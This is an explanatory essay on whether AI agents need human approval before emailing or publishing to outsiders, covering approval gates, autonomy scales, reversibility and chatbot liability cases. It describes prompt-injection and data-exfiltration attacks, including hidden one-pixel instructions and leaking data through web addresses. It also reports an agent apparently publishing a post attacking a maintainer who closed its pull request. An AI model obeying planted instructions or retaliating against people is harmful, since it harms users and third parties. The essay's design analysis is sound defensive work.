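# Should an AI agent need human approval before it contacts anyone outside?

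## The proposed rule and the argument for it

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools rather than only answering in a chat. Suppose a small furniture maker asks an agent to reorder hinges. The agent looks up the last invoice, works out that the stock will last three more weeks, and drafts an email asking the supplier for 400 hinges at the old price. The software around the agent can then send the email immediately or hold it until someone at the firm has read it.

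Under the proposed rule, a person would have to approve every message before an agent sends it to anyone outside or publishes it, unless someone has deliberately changed that setting. The rule would cover an order for hinges, a reply to an angry customer, a post on a public forum, and a note to a stranger confirming a meeting time.

### Where the approval happens

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to send an email. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function, such as "send email", and fills in the address, subject and body. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, calls this software the harness.

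Since the model only requests actions and the harness executes them, the harness can pause before executing one. An *approval gate* is a pause that lasts until a person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed action. Zhou and colleagues describe two looser arrangements that are also common. The agent may act first and have a person inspect the result, or it may run alone and halt only at a risk signal such as sensitive data or an irreversible step.

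*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes one way to build an approval gate. The workflow pauses and issues a token. A separate application shows the proposed action to a reviewer and returns the token with a success or a failure. If no reviewer answers within the time limit, the request goes to a second reviewer or to a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the action. If the furniture maker's reviewer is away on Friday, the order may have to wait until Monday.

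The *deploying system* is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and the accounts and software the agent runs in. An *outbound message* is anything the agent sends or publishes that reaches a party outside the deploying system. *Blanket approval* is the rule that every outbound message must pass an approval gate unless someone has deliberately changed the setting.

Several organisations already recommend something close to this. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the January 2025 announcement of an agent that worked in a web browser, said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as sending an email. By June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* listed actions that an agent should confirm with the user every time, immediately before taking them. These included sending, posting or submitting anything to a third party on the user's behalf. For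 some other actions, such as uploading files and logging in to a site the user had named, permission in the user's first request could be enough. The October 2026 version is more general. It asks developers to keep users in control of data transmission and other actions that are hard to reverse, and refers them elsewhere for the specific approval requirements.

The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* goes further for public channels, where it says an agent should write the text and report that a person must send it. The draft is for open-source software projects and was still under review in September 2026.

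Apache's rule is an instruction in a file that the agent reads, so it works only as long as the model follows it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has the developer write the rule into a policy engine between the agent and its tools, so it depends much less on the model's compliance. OpenAI now tells developers to put controls in both places.

### Levels of freedom and tiers of control

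Much of the writing on agents ranks them, or their actions, on numbered scales, and the scales run in opposite directions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank whole agents by how far their designers meant them to operate without the user. They name each level after the role left to the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on demand.
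- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any moment.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and feedback along the way.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs a sign-off on a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

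The highest level here gives the agent the most freedom. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also puts the most freedom at the top of its five-level scale for use at ExxonMobil. In that scale, the human role goes from "hands on" at the lowest level to "mind off" at the highest.

Other scales rank individual actions by how much control each one needs, so the highest level gives the agent the least freedom. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts actions into four tiers: the agent may act freely, must notify the user, must get approval, or may not act on its own. The AWS scale has three tiers.

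| Scale | What it ranks | Lowest step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Whole agents | User operates | User only observes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission for an agent or application | Human executes tasks by calling the agent | Agent decides within set policies |
| Bahidika | Single actions | Agent acts, software logs it | Forbidden, or several people must authorise it |
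| AWS | Single actions | Agent acts alone | Person must approve |

So "top-level treatment" for outbound messages could mean two opposite things. *Strictest tier* is a clearer name for the actions that an agent may take only after a person approves each one. (Bahidika's forbidden tier goes beyond this.) Blanket approval puts all outbound messages in the strictest tier and doesn't change how the rest of the agent's work is treated. The hinge-ordering agent could search the invoices, estimate the stock and pick a quantity without supervision, much as a level 4 agent would, but it would still need a person's approval before sending the email.

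The rule implies that an email to a supplier belongs with the actions that organisations usually control most closely. It does not imply that the agent writes bad emails. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs permission first.

AWS's baseline makes that grouping explicit. An agent may read data on its own, and a low-risk change to data needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, which can involve several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Taken literally, the baseline puts the email about hinges in the same category as a bank transfer and requires stricter approval for it than for a routine edit to the stock database.

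AWS only partly supports the blanket rule. On the same page, it calls routing *all* agent actions through human review a mistake, because reviewers tire and start approving without reading. AWS grades actions by risk and puts external communications in a single category. Bahidika splits that category, requiring approval for external communications on the user's behalf but only a notification and a chance to revoke for "non-critical emails." It isn't obvious which of the two the hinge order falls under, and Bahidika leaves such decisions to each deployer, since the same email may need no oversight in a test environment and full approval when sent from an executive's account.

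### The argument in five premises

No single source sets out the whole case for blanket approval. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Contact with outsiders can be told apart from an agent's other actions.
2. Nobody can take back a message once it has gone out.
3. Neither the agent nor a fixed rule can reliably pick out the harmless messages.
4. A person who looks at the drafts will catch the bad ones.
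5. The harm prevented is worth the delay and the labour.

If all five premises hold, a person should approve every outbound message before the agent sends it. Each premise supports a different word of that conclusion, so each would weaken the rule in a different way if it were false.

The harness can stop at the right time only if premise 1 holds. Identifying that time is easy when the agent calls a tool named "send email". But some agents work a computer through its screen, and the harness may then receive a click at a pair of coordinates, which doesn't show whether the button underneath reads "Send" or "Save". A person or other software then has to interpret the screen before any gate can block the click.

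Premise 2 is the reason for requiring approval *before* sending. If the firm could recall a bad email, a notification afterwards would be enough. Bahidika calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible. A notify tier that gives the user time to revoke non-critical emails is consistent with this only if the software waits until that time has passed before sending them.

The word *every* depends on premise 3, and the best evidence for that premise comes from security. *Prompt injection* is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent treats as an instruction. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An attacker emails hidden instructions to a user whose assistant has access to their mailbox. The assistant reads the email, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. An agent following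 planted instructions is a poor judge of whether its message is harmless. OWASP's remedies include having the user review each draft and press "send".

The case gives the rule only limited support. The assistant's job was to summarise mail, so it never needed to send anything. OWASP also proposes removing the sending function or giving the assistant read-only access, and either would have solved the problem without a reviewer. Approval is worth requiring when the agent has a real reason to write to people, as with the hinges.

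AWS accepts part of premise 3 and rejects the rest. It warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content cannot be used to classify a request as low-risk, because the attacker's text could sway it. But AWS assigns the classification to deterministic logic, meaning fixed rules that give the same answer whatever the planted text contains, and according to premise 3 such rules are unreliable. The main disagreement between blanket approval and its closest rival is probably whether fixed rules can separate harmless messages from harmful ones.

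The rule itself may weaken premise 4, which concerns the human reviewer, because someone who reviews every message has less attention for each. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4 agents. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved.

Premise 5 can be written as a small calculation. Let *p* be the share of drafts that would do harm, *d* the share of those that a reviewer stops, *H* the average harm of one such message, and *c* the cost of one review, delay included. Approving every message is better than approving none when

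*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

To use invented figures, if one draft in 500 would cost the firm $2,000 and the reviewer stops half of those, each review saves $2 on average. This only compares reviewing every message with reviewing none. If a simple rule could pick out the 50 riskiest drafts in the 500, and those carried nearly all the risk, reading the other 450 would cost nine times as much as reading the 50 and prevent almost no harm. Blanket approval is justified only if the inequality holds for the messages that a more selective rule would let through, where *p* is presumably smaller.

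### Two rivals, and what "by default" concedes

The closest alternative is *graded approval*, which sends only some messages to a person for approval, chosen by who receives them, how long they stay available and how easily they spread, or what they say. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar approach to agents in general, with human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The other alternative treats the user's request as the approval, so the furniture maker who typed "email the supplier and reorder" has already approved the email. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* page, which provides starting instructions for a personal agent, now takes this approach. Its earlier wording had the agent ask before sending any email.

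Both rivals are closer to the blanket rule than they look, because of the words "by default". Zhou and colleagues describe autonomy as a setting in the harness that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. A supporter of blanket approval can therefore accept a *standing permission*, which is approval given once for a described kind of message, so that later messages of that kind go out without anyone seeing them. After a year of such permissions, a firm that began with blanket approval and one that began with graded approval might have identical settings.

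They would still have got there differently, and the dispute is about who has to justify the change. If approval is always required, anyone who wants the agent to write unsupervised must give a reason, whereas a permissive default requires one from anyone who wants an approval requirement, and that person may find the best reason only after a bad message has gone out. The Apache Software Foundation defends its restriction on publishing in a similar way. It concedes that the restriction is wider than the law requires, but says it is simpler to maintain because it avoids case-by-case arguments, and invites projects to narrow it if they have a reason to.

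This means little unless changing the setting takes some thought. Under the letter of the rule, a user who clicks "always allow" just to stop the prompts has deliberately changed the setting. AWS would limit each standing permission to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, make it auditable and revocable, and either exclude higher-risk operations or require fresh confirmation at intervals. "Reorders from this supplier, up to 500 hinges, at the listed price" would be narrow enough. "All email" would be a "wildcard grant", which AWS says nobody should issue.

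## What counts as contact with an outsider

The furniture maker's agent might check the price of hinges on the supplier's website before it emails the supplier. Loading the page sends a request to the supplier's server, which probably keeps a record of it. Most people would count only the email as contact with an outsider, although both actions send data outside the firm.

Premise 1 was that an agent's contact with outsiders can be distinguished from its other actions. Whether that holds depends on what "external communication" means, and writers on agents use the phrase in two senses. The narrow sense is an *addressed message*, content that the agent sends or publishes for someone outside to read or act on. The wide sense is any *data flow* out of the deploying system, even one with no intended reader. Security writers generally use the wide sense, so someone who cites them to support requiring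 approval for all external communication may be arguing for a much broader rule than intended.

### Why security writers count every data flow

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three send out private data, as in OWASP's example of the mailbox assistant. Removing any one capability prevents this theft. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the reported attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out.

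That route can be much less obvious than an email. A web address can contain extra text after the server's name, and the server receives all of it. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the furniture maker's agent to open a page on the attacker's server, at an address that ends with the firm's bank balance. The page can be blank, because the attacker only needs to read the balance in the server's log. According to Willison, loading an image can carry data out in the same way, and so can a link the agent shows its user, if the user clicks it.

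Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this against Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by visiting a malicious site in its browser, so there was no message for anyone to approve.

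Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally".

Property C is even broader than a data flow because it includes any change of state, such as deleting a file on the firm's own server. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

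Meta doesn't ask a person to approve every data flow. In one of its examples, a travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private information. A person confirms each booking and payment, while software restricts web requests to addresses that trusted sources return. The assistant can't visit an address it composed itself, which blocks the bank-balance trick without a human reviewer.

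The Rule of Two also permits some contact that blanket approval would stop. If the hinge-ordering agent read only records written by the firm's own staff, it would lack property A and could email the supplier unsupervised. But it could still mistakenly order 4,000 hinges instead of 400. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or spam. The security argument is a good reason to control how an agent sends information out if it can read both hostile text and private data, but it has little bearing on emails that are simply wrong or unwanted.

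### Seven hard cases

All seven actions below send data out, so a rule based on the wide sense of contact would require approval for each one. A rule based on the narrow sense would require it for only some of them, though the software would sometimes have to check more than the tool's name to tell which.

**A web search** sends data to the company that runs the search engine, but nobody there treats the query as a message from the firm. The query may still reveal, for example, the name of a customer the firm hopes to win. If every search needed approval, a reviewer might have to check dozens of short queries for leaks in a single task.

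The effect of submitting a form depends on the website. A form that filters a catalogue by hinge size runs a search, a "contact us" form sends a message as an email would, and a checkout form places an order. Meta counts filling in forms under property C without distinguishing these cases. A rule about addressed messages has to distinguish them, but the harness often can't do so from the web request alone.

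**A calendar invitation.** Adding a meeting to the user's own calendar is internal. If the agent lists a supplier as a guest, the calendar service will typically email the supplier an invitation containing whatever the agent wrote in the title and notes. *Scammers abuse popular collaboration tools to send phishing emails* (CybersecAsia, 2026) reports a similar case, in which the security company Kaspersky found that attackers had used OpenAI's team invitations to send scam messages from legitimate company addresses. No agent took part, but the case shows that an invitation can carry a message. Because the agent may use the same tool with or without guests, the approval gate has to check the guest list.

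A push, which uploads code to a shared repository, is internal if the repository is private and a publication if it is public, though the command can be identical. Agents can also open a pull request, which proposes a change to the people who maintain a project. Willison points out that a single tool, GitHub's official connector for agents, could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and send their contents out in a pull request.

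A pull request also reaches a person. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, Willison writes that an agent apparently running on OpenClaw opened one on matplotlib, a Python charting library, in February 2026. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it, the agent's account published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison notes some doubt about how far the agent acted on its own. Either way, the pull request and the blog post were both messages addressed to someone, and a rule covering only email and chat would have missed them.

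A comment in a shared document is a message to the client if the client can open the document, though the harness may classify it as a file edit. The document service may also email the client about it. A comment can also reach the client later. If an agent leaves a blunt note for a colleague on Monday and the colleague shares the file with the client on Tuesday, the client can read the note. An approval gate on the agent can't prevent this, because a person shares the file after the agent has finished.

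**Text sent to the company that hosts the model.** IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), its guidance on deploying OpenClaw, notes that OpenClaw agents typically rely on an external model. The user's messages, along with files and emails the agent can access, may go to the model's provider automatically and without the user's explicit awareness. This is a disclosure to an outsider, possibly a larger one than any single email. But a person can't sensibly approve it each time, because the agent has to send text to the provider before every step of its work, even drafting. The firm has to decide what it will disclose earlier, when it chooses a provider and the files the agent may open.

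**A message to another firm's agent.** The definition has to include messages to software that acts for an outside party. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent to take orders, and no human there reads the email about hinges. If "addressed" meant addressed to a person, this order would need no approval, even though the supplier might still ship the hinges. The reply also matters to security, because it is text from outside and gives the furniture maker's agent property A.

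### The transcript button

Developers can overlook an outbound channel when it seems like simple record-keeping. For example, many support chatbots will email a customer a copy of the conversation. Security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that attackers could use this feature to send phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to deceive the recipient.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a feature that copies the whole chat into an email, so someone who controls what appears in the chat also controls much of the email. One chatbot let customers continue the conversation by email and didn't properly check who was writing. The researchers forged a sender address and used a simple prompt to make the chatbot send a phishing email from the company's own support address to the person whose address they had forged.

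Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe this as one case. They also say that most transcript services are vulnerable to some form of sender forgery, but give no count. They add that most security teams would treat the basic trick as informative rather than urgent.

A rule that lists tools by name can omit some that contact outsiders. For example, a developer who requires approval for "send email" could easily leave out "send transcript". The technology adviser Carl Heaton (2026) says in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that emailing a transcript is an action, not just a reply, and needs its own check.

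Software can restrict who an agent emails, so a person doesn't have to read every transcript that a customer requests. Dartmouth's *Email Tool*, a feature of the college's AI chat service, can send email only to the logged-in user's address. As long as the login is secure, an outsider can't use the tool to email a stranger.

### Approval at the network

A firm could avoid listing every tool by putting the approval check where data leaves the machine. NVIDIA does this in NemoClaw, its more secure version of OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only listed destinations. If it tries to reach any other, software called OpenShell holds the connection and prompts the operator to approve or deny it.

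The operator decides without seeing the text of the email. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the screen shows the destination's host name and port, the program that made the request and, if available, the type of web request and the path. Approval also adds the destination to the list of allowed destinations for as long as the sandbox exists, so an operator who allows a mail server for the hinge order also allows later emails through that server, whatever they contain. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

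The starting list determines which connections go through without a prompt. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described a default tier that allowed web search and several software download sites but no messaging services. A more permissive tier added services including Slack, Telegram and Outlook. An older version of the policy allowed GitHub and Telegram from the start, but NVIDIA now leaves both out until the operator enables them. Traffic to outside model providers goes through a separate gateway, so it presumably doesn't produce a prompt at each step.

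The two kinds of approval catch different failures. In the table, the firm has already allowed its mail server, a search engine and GitHub.

| Event | Network approval | Approval of addressed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens an attacker's web address with the bank balance in it | Holds the connection | Misses it |
| Agent emails an order for 4,000 hinges instead of 400 | Misses it | Reviewer can read the draft |
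| Agent emails the firm's mailbox contents to an attacker | Misses it | Reviewer can read the draft |
| Agent opens a pull request on a public project | Misses it | Reviewer can read the draft |
| Agent puts a customer's name in a search query | Misses it | Misses it |

A real demonstration resembles the third row. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* reports that a researcher named Sharbat persuaded a customer-service agent to email him the contents of a customer database. Sharbat's team had built the agent with a Microsoft tool and modelled it on a real company's bot. An agent that answers customers by email needs access to its mail server, so network approval would probably have let the records through. Anyone who read the draft would have seen that it was sending customer records to a stranger.

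The reverse was true of the attack on Antigravity, where holding requests to unlisted hosts for approval could have stopped the visit to the malicious site if the operator had noticed something wrong with the name. Neither gate helps with the search query, which would require judging whether the content is private.

NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for every unlisted connection in high-security environments, or when the operator doesn't yet know a new agent's behaviour well. That seems about right. Approval prompts should become rarer as the list of allowed destinations grows, but they also protect less, because the agent can send anything to a listed destination without approval.

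### The definition a workable rule needs

A rule that requires human approval needs to use the narrow sense of contact. Under the wide sense, people would have to approve searches, page loads and every exchange with an external model, and most of the approval requests would contain nothing they could judge.

The narrow definition has to classify actions by their effect, whatever the tool is called. An action is an outbound message if it ordinarily presents content to an outside party, or to software acting for that party, or places an order, booking or similar request with them. This includes calendar invitations with an outside guest, comments a client can read, pushes to a public repository, checkout forms and emailed transcripts. Searches, page loads and text sent to the model's provider don't count. Neither do messages that stay inside the firm, though some of those have done harm.

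Data flows that aren't messages still need controls, but software can handle most of them. It can limit which hosts the agent can reach, block addresses the agent composed itself, and reduce how much private data the agent can access. A person might approve each new destination. IMDA divides the work between people and software in a similar way. It lists "sending external communications on behalf of the organisation" among the actions that need human review, and separately advises firms to route outbound connections through a proxy, a relay that controls which services the agent can contact.

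With this definition, premise 1 mostly holds, but the firm must go through its tools and record what effects each one can have outside the firm, including any settings that change those effects, such as guest lists and sharing permissions. When the harness can't determine whether an action would reach an outsider, as with an unfamiliar web form, a firm that wants blanket approval has to hold the action for a person to review. An agent that writes only through a mail tool will rarely cause such holds, but one that fills in forms on unfamiliar websites could cause them all day.

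## Which messages can be taken back

Suppose the furniture maker's agent emails a supplier to order 4,000 hinges instead of 400, and the owner notices ten minutes later. The owner can't unsend the email, but a phone call will probably fix the problem if the supplier hasn't packed the order. If the agent had emailed the firm's customer list to the supplier by mistake, a phone call would help much less, because someone may already have read the list.

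Premise 2 was that nobody can take back a sent message. That is nearly always true of the message itself, which is presumably what Bahidika means by calling an email intrinsically irreversible. But the rule exists to prevent harm, so it matters more whether anyone can reverse the message's effects.

### Disclosure, commitment and attention

A message can have three main effects. It *discloses* something, which the recipient learns or comes to believe. It may make a *commitment*, a statement that binds the sender or that the recipient may reasonably act on. It also takes up the recipient's *attention*. The hinge order has all three effects. It reveals to the supplier what the firm is running out of, offers to buy, and takes someone a minute or two to process.

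Undoing an act restores the situation that existed before it, whereas correcting an act means taking a further step to limit the damage. Deleting an unsent draft undoes the drafting. Writing "please ignore my last email" is a correction, and it works only if the recipient reads it before acting on the first email. The correction is also an outbound message, so if every outbound message needed human approval, an agent that noticed its own mistake would have to wait for a person before it could warn the recipient.

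**Disclosure** is the hardest effect to reverse, because nobody can make the recipient forget. A stranger may agree to delete a leaked customer list, but the firm can't check that they did. The firm can make some disclosed information useless, for example by changing a leaked password, but it can't change its customers' dates of birth. The harm depends partly on whether the recipient was entitled to the information.

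False statements are easier to fix than leaked secrets. If the agent tells a customer that a plated hinge is stainless steel, a second email can give the customer the right information. A correction doesn't help when the agent leaks a secret, because the information is already accurate.

**Attention** can't be given back either, but the loss is usually small. An unwanted email might take one person 30 seconds to read. Sent to 10,000 people, the same email takes up about 83 hours in total. The loss to one person is larger when a false alarm wakes someone at night or a single volunteer gets a stream of requests.

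**Commitments** fall between the two. The sender can often cancel a promise, but may have to pay for it.

### Approval doesn't make a message reversible

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. Requiring approval is a decision about how the agent operates, while reversibility depends on what the tool does and how hard it is in practice to reverse the result. Assuming that a message is safer to send once a person has approved it confuses the two.

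One five-level scale ranks agents by what they can affect, and its top two levels differ only in how hard an agent's outside changes can be to reverse. An agent at the fourth level can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records. An agent at the fifth can also make changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it counted reversible and irreversible errors in its tests of Operator.

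If the owner misreads 4,000 as 400 and approves the order, the supplier receives the same email an unsupervised agent would have sent. In the inequality *p* × *d* × *H* > *c*, a good reviewer raises *d*, the share of harmful drafts stopped. Being able to take a message back lowers *H*, the harm done by each harmful draft that gets through. So if a quick phone call would undo nine tenths of the harm from one kind of mistake, reviewing for that mistake is worth only a tenth as much.

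### What it costs to cancel a promise

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

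Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check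 one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees (812.02 Canadian dollars in total).

Rivers awarded Moffatt the money they lost by relying on the chatbot's promise, rather than enforcing the promise as a contract. The amount therefore depended on what Moffatt had done before learning of the mistake. Correcting the chatbot's answer before Moffatt booked would have cost almost nothing. After the flights, updating the chatbot could help only later customers.

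The hinge order raises a question of contract law instead. Most US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, which appears in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and the section does not turn every automated exchange into a contract.

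The Act is much older than today's AI agents, but it covers a computer that a firm has programmed to order goods when stock runs low, which is close to this case. So the furniture maker couldn't escape the order for 4,000 hinges just by showing that nobody there had read it. Another section lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it and the individual reports it promptly and gains no benefit. That protects a customer who mistypes a quantity on the furniture maker's website, but the furniture maker would have to rely on the general law of mistake if its own agent made the error.

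Under ordinary contract law, a buyer can usually withdraw an order until the seller accepts it. If someone at the supplier processes orders each afternoon, the buyer may have several hours to withdraw. If the supplier also uses an AI agent, that agent could accept the order within seconds, and the buyer might have no chance to withdraw it for free.

### Recent decisions on chatbots' statements

In May 2026, German judges reached a result similar to the one in *Moffatt*. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, because the chatbot on its website described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the text used to train it contained no such claim.

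The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's false answers as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the association's warning, then added an instruction and a keyword filter to prevent them. The court took the easy repair as evidence that the company could control the chatbot. The repair didn't end the legal dispute, although the company had also declined to sign the undertaking that the association demanded. The court granted an injunction, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not final as of June 2026, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

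In December 2025, by contrast, a Chinese court found an AI provider not liable for false output from its chat application. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a user named Liang asked the general-purpose application about university admissions and received false information about a campus. During the argument that followed, the application generated a promise of RMB 100,000 in compensation if its information was wrong. Liang sued the provider for RMB 9,999.

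The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, because an AI system lacks the independent legal status to make a binding declaration. The court also found no evidence that the provider had used the application to express an intention to pay. According to Sixth Tone, it added that the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The judges also found that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the statement as a company commitment. Neither side appealed.

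Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares on its own website, whereas Liang was using an application that would discuss almost anything. A supplier who receives a purchase order from a regular customer's email account has at least as much reason for relying on it as Moffatt had for relying on the chatbot. A firm whose agent writes to suppliers therefore probably can't rely much on the Hangzhou decision.

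The United States still has little law on this. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June 2026. It notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would make a company responsible for its AI agents much as it is for its human agents.

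Proving that an agent had no authority to make a promise doesn't necessarily undo it, and the firm may still have to pay. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that an answer that doesn't change a contract may still mislead a customer, support a legal claim by someone who relied on it, or require the firm to investigate and correct the error.

Firms sometimes honour a chatbot's offer without a court ruling. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. A sales representative revoked the offer and said the real figure was $20,000, but after the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealer, it honoured the original offer, paying $7,162.79 more. No court heard the case, so it doesn't establish whether the dealer had to pay. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*,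 a law-journal post, cites a Reddit account in which an AI chat assistant invented an 80% discount and the customer placed an order for more than £8,000. No court has ruled on that account either.

### How long a message lasts

A message is also harder to correct when the correction has to reach more people. *Persistence* is how long a message stays available and how easily people can copy or find it. The channels below are listed roughly from least to most persistent.

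| Channel | Lifetime | Copying | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Ends with the call, unless someone records it | The listener has to repeat it or take notes | Impossible without a recording or notes |
| Chat message | Days to years, depending on the service | Forwarding or a screenshot | Members of the conversation |
| Email | Often years, in mailboxes and backups | Forwarding takes seconds | Anyone with access to a mailbox that holds it |
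| Public post | Until someone removes it, and longer in archives | Any reader or automated crawler | Usually anyone with a search engine |
| Software package | Indefinitely, on machines that downloaded it | Other software can download it automatically | Anyone who searches the public registry |

The order varies by column. A public post is usually easier for an ordinary reader to find than a software package, which is code that developers publish for others to install. But a package can spread without anyone reading it, because other programs can list it as a component and download it automatically. Removing the package from its registry may stop new downloads, but copies remain on other people's machines. The publisher can fix a bug by releasing a new version, which many users will eventually install. If the package contained a password, the publisher has to change the password, because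 the old copies still contain it.

Phone calls are the least persistent kind of message, but without a recording, the firm may be unable to find out what its agent promised and what it needs to correct.

A recipient can also move a message into a more persistent channel. In April 2025, a support bot at the AI coding company Cursor told one developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The bot had invented the policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the false claim circulated on the discussion sites Hacker News and Reddit before co-founder Michael Truell's public correction reached users.

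### Undo send, recall and delay

The "Undo send" feature in email programs works by briefly delaying the message. When a user clicks Send in Gmail, the program holds the email for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. If the user clicks Undo in that time, the email is never sent. After that, the feature can't stop it. An agent that sends email through a programming interface instead of clicking Send may bypass the delay.

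Message recall in Microsoft Outlook tries to remove a delivered email from the recipient's mailbox. It generally works only when the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, whose mail system controls both mailboxes, so it is almost useless for messages to outsiders. Many chat services can delete a message from everyone's screen because the same company runs the service for both sides, but this doesn't remove screenshots, and the recipient may already have read the message.

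Stopping the agent is no more reliable. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to the company's Work agent, warns that the stop button is not guaranteed to work and that users should consider an action done if it has already reached the external system.

A developer can give the owner more time to take a message back by having the harness queue each message and send it after a delay, such as an hour. During that hour, the hinge order has not been sent, and the owner can delete it at no cost. If nobody responds, the queue sends the message, whereas an approval gate would keep holding it.

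Suppose people notice a share *q* of the harmful messages before the interval ends. The delay then prevents an average of *p* × *q* × *H* in harm per message, and nobody has to read every draft. *q* will probably be smaller than *d*, because a person who has to approve a message at least opens it. But for something like a routine stock order, an hour's wait does so little harm that even a small *q* could justify it.

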